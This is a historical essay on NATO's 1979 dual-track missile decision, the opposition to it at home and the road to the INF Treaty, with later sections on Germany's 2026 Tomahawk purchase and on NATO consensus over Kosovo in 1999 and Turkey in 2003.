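British diplomats had told the Americans a week earlier that Bonn had "overreacted". They still wanted more long-range American weapons in Europe, because a West Germany that had lost confidence in NATO would be a danger whether or not its reasons were good. State Department officials had made much the same argument in August. West Germany was the most important military power in Europe but had no nuclear weapons of its own, so they thought it might never be fully satisfied with American guarantees, and Washington would have to reassure it from time to time, sometimes "in concrete form". In the inequality from the first section, the German estimate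 of the threat gave Bonn a large p·L, while much of the gain for London and Washington was V, the value of a calmer ally.

Norway, Denmark and the Netherlands worried more about détente, the easing of relations between the two blocs during the 1970s. Norway's ambassador, Kjeld Vibe, told the North Atlantic Council in November 1978 that new weapons must not obstruct arms control and that NATO should depend less on nuclear weapons. West Germany had even more to lose if détente collapsed. In spring 1979, *Paper Prepared by William Griffith of the National Security Council Staff* pointed out that six million West Germans visited East Germany every year, and that Moscow was hinting that such gains depended on good relations. So although the West German government was the most worried about the SS-20, it also had strong reasons not to provoke the Soviet Union over the missile.

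Not everyone in Washington thought the SS-20 was meant to intimidate Europe. In August 1979 Arva Floyd, an analyst in the State Department's intelligence bureau, disputed the view that the missile went far beyond what the Soviet Union needed for its defence. He thought Soviet planners expected a war to begin with conventional weapons, including an air offensive, and wanted the SS-20 as a backup to destroy NATO's nuclear weapons in Europe if the air offensive fell short.

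Interviews with Soviet officials after the Cold War give Floyd some support. A missile tester described the SS-20 as a replacement for obsolete missiles. A general claimed that it had let Moscow hold all of Europe hostage, but Burr thinks he was probably exaggerating in hindsight. Floyd's reading would have done little to reassure Blech, because which side would run out of medium-range weapons first depended on how many each had, whatever the Soviet Union's reasons for building its own.

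### From a study group to a plan

The Nuclear Planning Group began the formal work in October 1977, when it turned a task force on nuclear weapons in Europe into the High Level Group. David McGiffert, an American, chaired this committee of senior defence officials from the allied capitals. By spring 1978 its members supported an "evolutionary upward adjustment" in long-range weapons, but they had not said how many weapons this meant, and the Carter administration had not endorsed it.

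The other allies could see that the Americans were reluctant. In March 1978 Kevin Tebbit of the British defence ministry noted that since the group's meeting at Los Alamos, the Americans had tended to play down the case for long-range weapons and put more weight on battlefield weapons. Some American defence officials still wanted nuclear weapons in Europe mainly to win a battle there. This was part of the problem for Schmidt, who was appalled by an exercise scenario in which the fighting took place only in Germany.

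In June 1978 Carter ordered a review across the American government, set out in Brzezinski (1978), *Long-Range Theater Nuclear Capabilities and Arms Control*. The review compared four strategies: keeping roughly the existing forces with some reinforcement, deploying new missiles, seeking arms control alone, or combining missiles with arms control. It called the first "completely inadequate" as an answer to German concerns, and warned that missiles alone could cause a serious downturn in relations with Moscow. It made no recommendation but found much less wrong with the combination. State Department officials already saw a consensus forming around that option, and noted that Bonn needed arms control as a "cover" for supporting new weapons.

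American officials then took the idea to the allies, starting with the two most important. In October the British said that NATO would bargain from weakness until it had missiles of its own, and feared that talks would give governments "an excuse not to go ahead". They wanted the alliance to decide what it needed before it explored arms control. The West Germans wanted missiles and talks to go together. They also set a condition that shaped what followed: West Germany would accept no additional nuclear weapons on the ground unless other NATO countries accepted them too. Blech reminded the Americans that West Germany already had half of NATO's theatre nuclear weapons, meaning those for use within Europe, and said it was expected to be strong enough to beat the Russians but weaker than Luxembourg.

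The whole Council discussed arms control on 20 November 1978. The West German representative called arms control and the new weapons two sides of the same coin. The British representative accepted the phrase but wanted a clearer idea of the weapons first. In January 1979 the American, British, French and West German leaders met in Guadeloupe, where Schmidt said NATO's chain of possible responses had a missing link. Carter wrote in his notes that Schmidt seemed much more inclined than the others to appease the Soviets.

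Schmidt's behaviour at home explains some of that impression. Herbert Wehner, a powerful figure in his party, wanted no new American missiles on West German soil until talks with Moscow had begun. The Bavarian conservatives wanted them immediately, and Schmidt's liberal coalition partner wanted both missiles and talks. Schmidt mostly stalled. According to Griffith, he insisted that the SS-20 was primarily an American problem, that NATO had to deal with it collectively, that the missiles could not go only to West Germany, and that talks had to come before deployment. Schmidt felt he had been trapped over the neutron bomb, and Griffith warned that the two governments were heading for another controversy like it.

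In April 1979 the Council set up a Special Group to work out a position on arms control. Its chairman, Reginald Bartholomew, was also American. An internal US administration paper warned that some allies might try to make deployment "hostage to the outcome" of the talks. The Special Group's report guarded against this by describing arms control as "a complement to, not a substitute for" new weapons.

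David Aaron, Carter's deputy national security adviser, toured the capitals in July. According to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Call on the Secretary of State by Mr David Aaron*, a British record of his visit to London, he proposed 36 launchers with four cruise missiles each for Britain, 12 launchers each for Belgium and the Netherlands, and others for West Germany and Italy. Belgian leaders were seriously interested but worried about reactions in the Netherlands. The Dutch government wanted to help but was afraid of its public. Italian officials were interested, though nobody knew what their new government would think. The Germans wanted a specific arms control proposal to accompany the decision, but Aaron found their ideas too complicated to finish by December. He asked the British to help make them more practical.

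By late September both groups had completed their reports. Their chairmen combined the recommendations in one paper, the Integrated Decision Document, so governments would consider the missiles and the offer of talks together.

### The terms, and whom they satisfied

The plan called for 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles, each with a single warhead and able to reach Soviet territory. The High Level Group wanted more than a token force, partly so that Moscow would not think it could fire on western Europe while its own territory stayed safe. But 572 warheads were far fewer than the 3,900 that the group expected the Soviet medium-range force to have by the mid-1980s. The gap was deliberate, because matching the Soviet force might make NATO seem able to fight a nuclear war in Europe without American strategic weapons, which would also weaken coupling.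 Schmidt publicly asked for a "sufficient counterweight" rather than parity.

The Pershing IIs would go to West Germany, where they would replace older Pershings one for one. They could hit urgent targets quickly, and Burr thinks this may mean that NATO planners had considered striking Soviet missiles before launch. Cruise missiles were cheaper and easier to spread among several countries. The U.S. Department of Defense's *US Proposal for NATO Long-Range TNF Modernization* (1979) estimated lifetime costs of about $2.4 billion for the Pershing force and about $2.5 billion for the much larger cruise missile force.

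Schmidt was still interested in putting cruise missiles on ships, which would have meant that no government had to find bases for them. Aaron told the British that such missiles would be expensive, militarily ineffective and a weaker deterrent. American officials preferred land because the missiles would be visible there and more allies could take part. Accepting missiles on its own soil was hard for a government, so doing it would show Moscow a resolve that putting them on ships could not.

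Control of the missiles was less contentious than it had been in the 1960s. The British did not want West Germany to take part in any system that could reach the Soviet Union, and the West Germans did not want to either. Lutsch traces West Germany's refusal of nuclear sharing, under which the host would operate missiles with American warheads, to February 1978. In a speech in March 1979, Schmidt cited the failure of the Multilateral Force as one reason for West Germany to let others lead on such weapons. NATO's American commander, Alexander Haig, tried to change Schmidt's mind in June and failed. The United States would therefore own and operate the missiles in West Germany. Other host countries could ask for a dual-key arrangement but would have to pay for the equipment.

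Deploying missiles in several states met Bonn's condition that another country on the continent also host them. Britain's agreement did not count towards this. The High Level Group planned cruise missiles for Belgium and the Netherlands as well as West Germany, but the Belgian and Dutch governments were both wavering by the end of the year. Italy's offer, which came at the end of the process, was important out of proportion to the number of missiles it would host, because it supplied the second continental host that Carter had lacked in 1978, even if Belgium and the Netherlands both dropped out.

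Washington asked all allies, including those that would not host missiles, to support the decision publicly and help pay for it. It never suggested bases in Denmark, Norway, Greece or Turkey. American officials expected NATO's common fund to cover about $164 million of construction costs. They also wanted deployment to begin at almost the same time in all the host states, so that no government would have to go first.

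The United States suggested withdrawing 1,000 older American warheads late in the process, in the integrated document. This reassured governments that feared for détente, because they could tell their publics that the new missiles would not increase NATO's nuclear stockpile. The stockpile would in fact shrink by 1,000 warheads, since the NATO (1979) communiqué included the 572 new ones in the reduced total, which meant removing 1,572 old ones. Washington gave up little, because the old warheads were outdated and the Pentagon had wanted to remove them for years.

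The offer of talks had to satisfy governments that wanted them for opposite reasons. It proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiate alone, as part of the next round of strategic arms talks, and first seek equal and verifiable limits on their land-based missiles. A new committee would let the allies follow the negotiations. The West German government got a less detailed proposal than it had wanted in July, but it could now tell voters that NATO was trying to make some of the missiles unnecessary.

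Even if the ministers approved the missiles in December 1979, the first would not be ready until near the end of 1983. This delay helped to reconcile the British and West German demands, because NATO could make its decision before the talks, as Britain wanted, and still leave time for talks before deployment, as Schmidt wanted.

The terms did not settle whether talks could remove the need for the missiles. The Special Group had said in a preliminary report that this "zero option" would be harmful, and U.S. Department of Defense officials wrote that NATO would need some new weapons even if arms control succeeded. West German delegates had also argued against a zero option in both groups. In mid-September, however, their government supported it, provided that the Soviet Union gave up its missiles too. Lutsch argues that Schmidt expected Moscow never to agree. The ministers then said only that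 they would examine NATO's needs "in the light of concrete results", which could mean fewer missiles to a British minister and none to a Dutch one.

### The objections of November and December

On 6 October Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, offered to reduce his medium-range weapons in the western Soviet Union if NATO deployed no new ones. The allies found the offer unacceptable, partly because he had not said whether he would stop deploying the SS-20. When their ambassadors discussed the integrated document on 6 November, West Germany's representative, Rolf Pauls, warned them not to give the impression that Moscow could intimidate the alliance.

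At that meeting, the Dutch ambassador asked that the document quote the Special Group on the possibility of arms control succeeding well enough for NATO to consider suspending its plans. He called this a theoretical option. The others agreed, as long as the text balanced the quotation appropriately. The change did not require any ally to give up missiles, and it gave the Dutch government something to show its parliament.

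Jørgensen (1979), in *Udenrigsministerielt notat om dobbeltbeslutningen i 1979*, recorded the American ambassador's account of a dinner conversation with the Danish prime minister. The prime minister did not want to join a new arms build-up before testing whether the Soviet Union would stop the arms race. The ambassador replied that a delay could turn wavering senators against SALT II, the strategic arms treaty awaiting ratification. He also cited a research institute's revised estimate of the missile balance, which now favoured Moscow. The prime minister suggested that the revision might be connected to the argument over the missiles.

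The ambassador added privately that the American vice president, Walter Mondale, might telephone the prime minister. Denmark had also just decided to cut 100 million kroner from its defence budget, which was unlikely to improve its standing in Washington. The SALT argument was well chosen because the Danish government cared about détente and was being warned that its own proposal would damage détente. In the inequality, the Americans were raising R, the harm Denmark would suffer by breaking with its allies.

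On 28 November the Danish ambassador, Anker Svart, formally proposed that NATO postpone the decision for six months and meanwhile demand an immediate Soviet freeze on the SS-20 and the Backfire. Nobody supported him. The British ambassador called postponement impractical and harmful, and Pauls said Americans might conclude that Europeans were not interested in defending Europe.

At the same meeting the Dutch ambassador, Carl Barkman, criticised the figure of 572 as "worst case" thinking and proposed that NATO approve limited production now and decide on deployment after reviewing the results of the talks. Aaron rejected this too, saying the White House could not ask Congress to pay for missiles that nobody had agreed to deploy. Carter had faced the same difficulty with the neutron bomb, although this time the Dutch at least offered support for production.

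Besides the problem with Congress, the second decision in Barkman's idea would have changed what Moscow stood to lose by refusing a deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping the SS-20s is worth 10 to the Soviet Union, and a deal under which neither side has such missiles is worth 0. All 572 NATO missiles would do it 15 of harm, and fewer missiles would do proportionally less. Suppose also that any government that still has to decide again is as likely to refuse as to accept.

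| What happens if the talks fail | Expected harm from NATO's missiles | Moscow's result if it refuses a deal |
|---|---|---|
| All the missiles arrive | 15.0 | −5.0 |
| Belgium and the Netherlands decide later on 48 missiles each | 13.7 | −3.7 |
| NATO decides again on all of them | 7.5 | +2.5 |

Moscow does better by making a deal in the first two cases, but if NATO has to decide everything again, Moscow does better by refusing and waiting for the allies to quarrel. Two hesitant hosts out of five make little difference as long as the other three keep their promises.

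The result also depends on how much Moscow valued the SS-20. If Floyd was right that Soviet planners saw it as essential insurance, its value might be 20, and Moscow would refuse a deal even if all 572 missiles were certain to arrive. The High Level Group had assumed that the missiles would give the Soviet Union enough incentive to negotiate seriously. Burr considers this assumption mistaken, though the final outcome of the talks came only in the 1980s.

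On 12 December Belgium and the Netherlands did not commit themselves to taking their missiles. Belgium said it would accept them in six months if the talks had made no progress, and the Netherlands said it would wait two years before deciding. The other ministers let both reservations stand and approved all 572 missiles after "taking note of the positions of certain members", in the words of the communiqué.

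The allies refused to delay the decision six months for Denmark but allowed Belgium to postpone its own by six months. A short delay would have mattered little in itself, because the missiles would not arrive until 1983. But Denmark's proposal would have left the whole alliance without a decision and invited Moscow to make offers in the meantime. The Belgian and Dutch reservations each left 48 missiles in doubt, according to the figures Aaron gave in July, which together made up about a sixth of the force.

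Any doubtful government could still have vetoed the decision, because NATO decided by consensus. France, which had left NATO's integrated military structure, did not attend, and none of the other allies blocked the decision. Norway, which had been among the sceptics a year earlier, supported it. The CIA's *Norway* (1980), written the following month, reported that the prime minister's support was not a major political issue at home, although he was being criticised for handling it clumsily. Danish ministers could say that they had asked for a delay, and Dutch ministers could say that they had accepted no missiles. A veto would have given them little more to tell their voters, and one small country would have been blamed for the failure.

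### Who led

The United States ran most of the process. Americans chaired both groups, proposed the size and mix of the force, and supplied the intelligence. Aaron opened both of the November meetings with news of another SS-20 base. At the first, he added that a new, more dispersed pattern of deployment could make the missiles harder to track. The other ambassadors had few ways to check this. But American officials rejected a proposal for a secret propaganda campaign in Europe against the Soviet missiles. The CIA's leaders said the campaign did not fit the agency's policies.

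Yet the United States had entered the process without believing that it needed the missiles. According to the American paper of April 1979, the main danger was that West Germany might begin to doubt that it could rely on the United States and NATO for its security. Even in November Aaron denied that the SS-20 had separated American strategic forces from the defence of Europe. He said the problem was that the Soviets might come to believe it had. The High Level Group had used the same reasoning in April, writing that the Soviets might form such a belief, "however incorrectly". This allowed both governments to support the missiles without Washington admitting, or Bonn having to prove, that the American guarantee had weakened.

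*Conflict and cooperation in intra-alliance nuclear politics* (Spohr Readman, 2011) draws on the archives of several allies and concludes that the decision owed most to Schmidt's thinking and initiative. It also credits West German, British and Norwegian officials, and argues that the United States "did not truly lead". Burr gives the Carter administration a central role. He argues that the administration was slow to support the missiles, decided that political and diplomatic pressures made them necessary, and then helped to build a consensus around them.

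The two accounts can be reconciled. Schmidt led in 1977, but "led" is probably too strong a word for his role in 1979. He raised the problem in a speech in London in October 1977, and his conditions determined where the missiles could go and ensured that talks would accompany them. But he did not want to sponsor the solution. In the spring of 1979 he was insisting that the matter was primarily American, and he could hardly have toured Europe asking other governments to accept nuclear missiles on West Germany's behalf. Each government won some of the arguments over details. Bonn got the second host country and the offer of talks it wanted, while Washington kept the missiles on land and avoided a detailed negotiating position, which it thought nobody could finish in time.

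The American wish to reassure Bonn helps explain which objections Washington could accept, though it cannot have been the only motive, since military planners saw real uses for the Pershing II. Washington could readily withdraw old warheads, accept a sentence about zero missiles and leave two host countries undecided, as long as the decision was firm and West Germany was not the only host. Postponing the decision would have left Schmidt exposed for the second time in two years.

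## Whether the 1979 commitment held, 1980 to 1987

The first missiles reached Britain, Italy and West Germany in November 1983, as NATO had planned. Belgium and the Netherlands put off their decisions until 1985. By the time the missiles arrived, Helmut Schmidt, who had done most to put the problem on NATO's agenda, was no longer chancellor and his party had voted to refuse them.

### Opposition at home

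The 1979 terms left four years for talks before the first deployment, and opponents of the missiles used that time to organise. The Krefeld Appeal, a West German petition launched in November 1980, collected more than four million signatures by its organisers' count. About 300,000 people demonstrated in Bonn in October 1981, and roughly 400,000 in Amsterdam a month later. The protests peaked in October 1983, when about 550,000 people gathered in The Hague, nearly 4 percent of the Dutch population. *The Demise of the INF Treaty* (Lunn and Williams, 2019), a paper by two former members of NATO's staff, says the opposition also included people who supported nuclear deterrence but thought these missiles unnecessary.

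In West Germany the dispute split Schmidt's Social Democrats. Schmidt threatened to resign in 1981 if they abandoned the 1979 decision, and in April 1982 a party congress postponed its vote on the missiles until the autumn of 1983. His coalition collapsed before then, mainly because the Free Democrats wanted deeper spending cuts. They changed sides, and on 1 October 1982 parliament elected the Christian Democrat Helmut Kohl chancellor. When the Social Democrats voted on the missiles in November 1983, only 14 of about 400 delegates sided with Schmidt.

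Kohl won the March 1983 election, held during a recession, even though polls found that most West Germans opposed the deployment. On 22 November the Bundestag approved it by 286 votes to 226, with one abstention. In Putnam's terms, Kohl's win-set depended on a parliamentary majority, and the peace movement had mostly won over the Social Democrats, who were now in opposition. If the Free Democrats had not left Schmidt's coalition after a quarrel over the budget, he would have needed opposition votes to keep his promise, or he might have asked NATO for a delay. That quarrel therefore probably helped the deployment as much as anything in the 1979 text did.

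| Host state | Missiles planned | Position in December 1979 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 108 Pershing II, 96 cruise | Accepted, with another continental host | Deployment from November 1983 |
| Britain | 160 cruise | Accepted | Deployment from November 1983 |
| Italy | 112 cruise | Accepted | Deployment from November 1983 |
| Belgium | 48 cruise | Would accept in six months if talks failed | First 16 in March 1985 |
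| Netherlands | 48 cruise | Would decide in two years | Accepted in November 1985, none arrived |

Belgium's six-month delay lasted more than five years. The Dutch prime minister, Ruud Lubbers, also delayed, but he made the decision conditional. In June 1984, when the Soviet Union had 378 SS-20s, his government announced that it would take all 48 missiles if the Soviet Union had more than that on 1 November 1985. If the number had not grown, the Netherlands would take none. If Moscow and Washington had reached an agreement, it would accept a share of whatever missiles the agreement allowed.

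NATO counted 441 Soviet SS-20s at the deadline. Lubbers agreed to a 1988 deployment despite a petition with more than 3.7 million signatures, and could say that Soviet leaders had made the choice for him. His condition worked because it specified a number of missiles and a date. If he had promised to decide "if the talks fail", his coalition would have argued about whether they had failed.

### Denmark's footnotes

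Denmark was not going to host any missiles, but its parliament still wanted to influence the deployment. In September 1982 the Social Democrats, who had supported the NATO decision in government three years earlier, went into opposition there too. The new centre-right minority government under Poul Schlüter had a majority for its economic policy but not for its security policy, and in December parliament suspended Denmark's contribution to the cost of building the missile bases.

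Between 1982 and 1988 the Danish opposition passed resolutions that forced Schlüter's ministers to take increasingly critical positions in NATO, mainly by "footnoting" its communiqués, according to *‘Footnoting’ as a political instrument* (2011). NATO could then issue a communiqué with its text unchanged and a note recording Denmark's disagreement. This gave the government an alternative to silence or a veto when it could not agree but could not risk blocking the other allies.

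Schlüter could have called an election over the resolutions. *„Ostpolitikkens anden fase“. Socialdemokratiet og sikkerhedspolitikken 1975-88* describes how he preferred to stay in office and accept them, although this brought conflict at home and criticism from allies. His ministers therefore went to NATO meetings to register objections they did not share.

Historians explain the policy differently. *Footnotes as an expression of distrust?* argues that Denmark and Greece, which both added dissenting notes, had lost trust in NATO's ability and willingness to protect their interests, and that anti-Americanism was politically convenient. *Forspil til fodnoter. Socialdemokratiets udenrigs- og sikkerhedspolitik 1979-82* points to trouble before 1982, including Denmark's refusal to join the American-led boycott after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and its repeated violations of NATO's consultation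 procedures. Burr thinks American officials very likely had the Danes in mind when they warned in 1979 that some allies might make deployment "hostage" to arms talks.

Distrust explains only part of the timing. The Danish and West German Social Democrats had both supported the decision in office and turned against it in opposition. A government that breaks with its allies incurs R, the penalty in the first section's inequality, in every later negotiation, while an opposition party incurs very little of it. Schmidt (2018) notes that Norway, too, had a majority on security policy to the left of its Conservative government in the early 1980s. An agreement that takes four years to carry out depends on the opposition parties as well as the ministers who signed it.

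The footnotes did not prevent any missile deployments. They embarrassed NATO, but the other allies could tolerate them because nothing in the plan depended on Danish territory. In April 1988 the opposition went further and passed a resolution telling the government to notify visiting warships that Denmark did not accept nuclear weapons in its ports. The United States and Britain did not disclose which of their ships carried nuclear weapons, so the resolution threatened to keep their navies away. According to *The 1988 National Election*, Schlüter told parliament he feared for the agreements under which allies would reinforce Denmark in a war. This time he called an election, and the footnote period ended that year.

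### Talks with Moscow and with the allies

The United States alone negotiated with the Soviet Union, but about missiles on other countries' soil. To keep the allies involved, NATO turned the Special Group of 1979 into the Special Consultative Group, where officials from the allied capitals discussed the American position under an American chairman. A German official told Lunn and Williams that the Americans presented papers and the Europeans modified them. Another said that in the talks on strategic weapons, by contrast, the allies had only been given information.

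This is good evidence that the allies felt consulted, though officials are likely to remember a successful policy they worked on favorably. The group also had a domestic purpose. An American official described its job as "the political management of the issue" in addition to arms control. A minister facing a hostile parliament could say that his government was helping to shape an offer that might make the missiles unnecessary.

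On 18 November 1981, shortly before the talks opened in Geneva, President Ronald Reagan simplified that offer. The United States would cancel its new missiles if the Soviet Union gave up all its SS-20s and the older missiles they were replacing. Schmidt's government had supported this "zero option" in 1979.

Lunn and Williams write that Reagan's administration first adopted the zero option for public relations, assuming Moscow would never accept it. The proposal also contradicted the military case for NATO's missiles, which did not depend on the SS-20. In 1982 a British official called it a "non-starter" for that reason, but conceded that NATO could accept it on political grounds if Moscow gave up its SS-20s. The offer was therefore useful to allied governments even if Moscow rejected it, but they would find it hard to refuse the deal if Moscow accepted.

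In July 1982 the two chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, acted without instructions and worked out a more modest compromise on a walk in the Jura mountains near Geneva. Each side would have 75 launchers in Europe. Each American launcher would carry four cruise missiles, for a total of 300 warheads, and each Soviet launcher would carry one SS-20 with three warheads, for a total of 225. The United States would give up the Pershing II, which could reach its targets in minutes rather than the hours a cruise missile took. The Soviet Union would also freeze its SS-20s in Asia at 90.

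Both capitals rejected the plan. Officials in Washington objected to giving up the fast Pershing II while Moscow kept its own fast missiles. Schmidt later said he would have accepted the plan, and complained that nobody had consulted him. West Germany, which was due to receive all the Pershing IIs, had the most at stake of any ally but no part in the decision to reject a deal that would have removed them. The consultation that officials praised evidently worked better for formal negotiating positions than for a secret proposal.

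In March 1983, when the allies were worried that the zero option looked inflexible, Reagan offered to accept any equal number of warheads on each side as an interim step. The Soviet Union wanted no new American missiles in Europe. Its delegation walked out of the talks on 23 November, the day after the Bundestag vote.

The High Level Group's forecast of early, serious Soviet bargaining was wrong. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to resume talks only in November 1984, and the Soviet Union accepted zero missiles almost eight years after NATO's decision. According to Burr, some people in Moscow saw the decision as the "last drop" that left them with nothing to lose by invading Afghanistan. Arva Floyd, the State Department analyst who thought the SS-20 was a wartime backup, had made a better forecast in August 1979. He expected the Soviet Union to open with a simple proposal, such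 as a freeze, to rally opposition in western Europe. In March 1982 Brezhnev announced a freeze on missiles in the European part of the Soviet Union.

### Why Moscow signed

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. In February 1987 he dropped his demand that a deal on these missiles be tied to limits on Reagan's missile defence programme, and in July he accepted their complete elimination. Kohl agreed in August to give up West Germany's 72 older Pershings, removing one of the last obstacles. On 8 December Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American.

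Supporters of the deployment argue that NATO's firmness produced the 1987 INF Treaty, since the Soviet Union would hardly have made concessions to remove missiles that NATO had failed to deploy. In his memoirs, Gorbachev compared the Pershing IIs to a pistol held to his country's head. But when the first of those missiles arrived, his predecessors left the talks instead of making concessions.

The previous section's invented numbers help separate the effect of NATO's deployment from that of a new Soviet leader. Leaders who valued the SS-20s at 20 would refuse a deal worth 0 even if NATO's missiles did them 15 of harm, because refusing still left them with 20 − 15 = 5. If Gorbachev valued the SS-20s at only 5, refusing would leave him with 5 − 15 = −10, so he would sign. Without NATO's missiles, he would refuse and keep his 5. On these figures, the treaty required both the deployment and a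 new leader.

That conclusion depends on a deal having no value to Gorbachev in itself. But he also wanted better relations with the West and less military spending. If those were worth 6 to him, he would have given up the SS-20s even with no American missiles in Europe. This is a real possibility, since in December 1988 he announced a cut of half a million troops without demanding anything in return. Yet he bargained over the missiles for two years, which suggests that he placed some value on the SS-20s.

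The peace movement's influence on the terms of the treaty is clearer than its influence on the timing. The movement failed to prevent the deployment, and before November 1983 it may have delayed an agreement by giving Moscow hope that protests would stop the missiles without Soviet concessions. But Lunn and Williams regard public opposition as a significant reason why governments pursued arms control seriously and adopted the zero option. Without that pressure, NATO would more likely have asked for equal numbers above zero, as its military planners preferred. Gorbachev's change of policy seems to best explain when the agreement was reached, and the deployment seems to best explain what he could get in exchange.

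Some officials still complained that the treaty reopened the gap in NATO's forces that the missiles had filled, but few governments wanted to argue about it again. According to Lunn and Williams, most members preferred to avoid the subject of NATO's nuclear weapons for the next two decades.

### A promise between two governments

The INF Treaty ended in August 2019, after the United States accused Russia of deploying a forbidden missile and withdrew. In February 2019, when new American missiles in Europe seemed possible, Lunn and Williams argued that the allies would have to relearn the habit of close consultation. They wanted a new High Level Group, including France this time, to study whether NATO needed to respond militarily at all. They said the United States should "lead but listen", consult all the allies equally and keep arms control in the policy.

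The next deployment plan came in July 2024, during a NATO summit in Washington, when the American and German governments announced in a joint statement that American long-range weapons would deploy periodically to Germany from 2026. Newsbeast's *Η Γερμανία «φορτώνει» Tomahawk απέναντι στη Ρωσία* lists SM-6 missiles, Tomahawk cruise missiles and, later, hypersonic missiles. Unlike the 1979 decision, the plan did not come from a NATO committee, named no second host and offered Russia no talks. The Bundestag did not vote on it. All the weapons were conventional, which made a lighter procedure easier to defend than it would have been in 1979.

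The United States dropped the plan after the change of president. In May 2026, after Chancellor Friedrich Merz criticised Donald Trump's conduct of the war with Iran, Trump announced the withdrawal of 5,000 troops from Germany. Anadolu Agency's *How Germany plans to fill deterrence gap after US shelves Tomahawk deployment* reported that Pentagon officials had confirmed the missile battalion would not come either. The German defence ministry at first denied that the cancellation was final. Newsit's *Διχογνωμία στη Γερμανία για την ανάπτυξη πυραύλων Tomahawk* (2026) reported Merz as saying that the Americans did not have enough of the missiles themselves.

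The quarrel may not have been the main reason. *US likely to cancel missile deal with Germany* (Şimşek, 2026) cites a Politico report that American officials feared Russian retaliation and worried about stocks depleted by the war. If that report is right, the United States had come to see the deployment as a provocation, much as European protesters had in 1983, while Germany still wanted it.

An alliance decision might have been harder for Trump to drop in 2026. Reagan inherited the 1979 commitment from Carter and carried it out, and abandoning it would have politically exposed several governments that had defended the missiles at home. Trump's reversal disappointed only the German government. But Reagan also wanted the missiles, and consultation in Brussels would not have refilled American stocks in 2026. The lack of an alliance decision probably made Trump's reversal easier but did not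 cause it.

Germany then decided to buy the weapons itself. Merz announced the purchase of Tomahawks and Typhon ground launchers in July 2026, after the two governments signed a letter of intent at NATO's Ankara summit. *Germany to buy US Tomahawks in shift toward own long-range capability* (Defense News, 2026) reported that German government sources expected American approval in August. Washington still decides whether and when to deliver the missiles, but once Germany owns them, a later American president cannot simply withdraw them.

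By autumn the two governments had not formalised the sale, although Berlin had set aside almost €3.4 billion. The missile analyst Fabian Hoffmann, in *Germany's Tomahawk Procurement*, thinks it will probably go ahead and the money would buy about 440 missiles. UNIAN's *Німеччина закупить тисячі ракет європейського виробництва* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reports that deliveries could be up to five years late. Hoffmann (2026) reported in *This Week in Missiles, 12 November 2026* that the manufacturer, RTX, was looking for German suppliers in November to help it build more than 1,000 Tomahawks a year.

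Germany is negotiating to buy thousands of cheaper cruise missiles called Anthem, which an American start-up plans to build in Leipzig. Sources say the missiles have a range of more than 2,000 kilometres. Denmark announced in October that it would buy them too.

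## Kosovo in 1999 and Turkey in 2003: consent, refusal and a change of forum

In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop its forces from killing and expelling ethnic Albanians in the province of Kosovo. Nobody had attacked a NATO member, so the treaty did not oblige any ally to help. Greek voters overwhelmingly opposed the war, but their government let it go ahead. Four years later, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq, three allies blocked plans to defend Turkey until the others took the question to a different committee. Turkey's parliament then refused to let American troops use the country's territory, despite an offer worth billions of dollars.

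### Greece and the air campaign

Some allied governments saw the bombing as a humanitarian duty, while others worried that NATO would seem to be attacking a sovereign state. The allies first sought United Nations authority, but never submitted a resolution because Russia signalled that it would veto it. The North Atlantic Council then debated whether to go to war without that authority. According to Gallis, the governments decided that the consent of all 19 members would give the campaign some legitimacy. The debate took several days while people in Kosovo were dying, but officials who took part thought that consensus mattered more than speed.

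Greece could therefore have done a lot of damage by objecting. FOI reports polls showing that 95 percent of the Greek public opposed the intervention, but the government did not break silence. It knew that its allies wanted to act, and it held its burden fairly low by keeping its forces out of the combat missions. If Greece had stopped the war on its own, it would have lost a lot of goodwill.

The allies also divided the campaign into steps. Before it began, they agreed on three phases of targets, and the Council had to consent before NATO moved from one to the next:

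| Phase | Targets |
|---|---|
| I | Air defences, airfields and concentrations of troops |
| II | Bridges, fuel depots and other infrastructure that civilians also used |
| III | Sites linked to Serb repression, such as police headquarters, often in cities |

A hesitant government could agree to the first phase without accepting the third. Journalists at the time claimed that every government had to approve every target, and blamed France for delays. Gallis, drawing on interviews and the memoirs of NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, found that the Pentagon, the White House and the British government did most to hold up attacks in the later phases. So the United States, the dominant ally, was one of the more cautious members once the bombing had started.

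Because members could consent to the operation without taking part, NATO could act in the name of all of them, including Greece, where voters were almost unanimously opposed. But a consensus decision gives commanders little indication of which members will fight. Greece made its position clear, so they could plan without Greek aircraft.

The problem was harder to manage in Afghanistan, where NATO led an international force from 2003. Many allies sent troops but placed national restrictions, called caveats, on where and how NATO's commanders could use them. Military leaders from some other countries complained that their own soldiers were taking more than their share of the risks and casualties. FOI thinks the consensus rule arguably made caveats easier to impose. Commanders did get governments to reduce their caveats by pressing them in public and in private.

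Some governments might have sent nobody if they had needed to vote for the mission and accept equal risks. A battalion that can only patrol a quiet province still frees another one to fight elsewhere, but a commander who counts it as fully available will overestimate what the force can do.

### Turkey's defence and the committee without France

Early in 2003 the United States asked NATO to start planning Turkey's defence in case Iraq attacked it during the coming war. It also wanted allies to replace some American forces in the Balkans. France, Germany and Belgium objected that agreeing would amount to accepting that Iraq had obstructed the United Nations weapons inspectors, which they considered unproven, and would provide a pretext for war. They mainly opposed the invasion, but the part of the dispute that came before NATO was the request to plan Turkey's defence.

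On 6 February the secretary general, George Robertson, started a silence procedure with the support of the other 16 members. RFE/RL (2003) reported on 10 February that all three governments had sent letters of objection by that day's deadline. Fear of isolation probably influenced Greece in 1999, but it was much weaker for three governments acting together, two of them among the largest in Europe.

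Turkey itself then requested consultations under Article 4. This made the objectors' position more awkward, because they now had to refuse both the United States and Turkey, which borders Iraq and said it felt threatened.

The United States proposed taking the matter to the Defence Planning Committee, on which France had not sat since leaving NATO's integrated military structure in 1966. Germany was willing to help Turkey and dropped its opposition. Belgium, now the only opponent, proposed amendments to the draft decision, and the ambassadors discussed them at length. According to NATO's record of his statement, Robertson announced on 16 February that the committee's 18 members had agreed. The allies sent surveillance aircraft and Patriot air defence missiles to Turkey.

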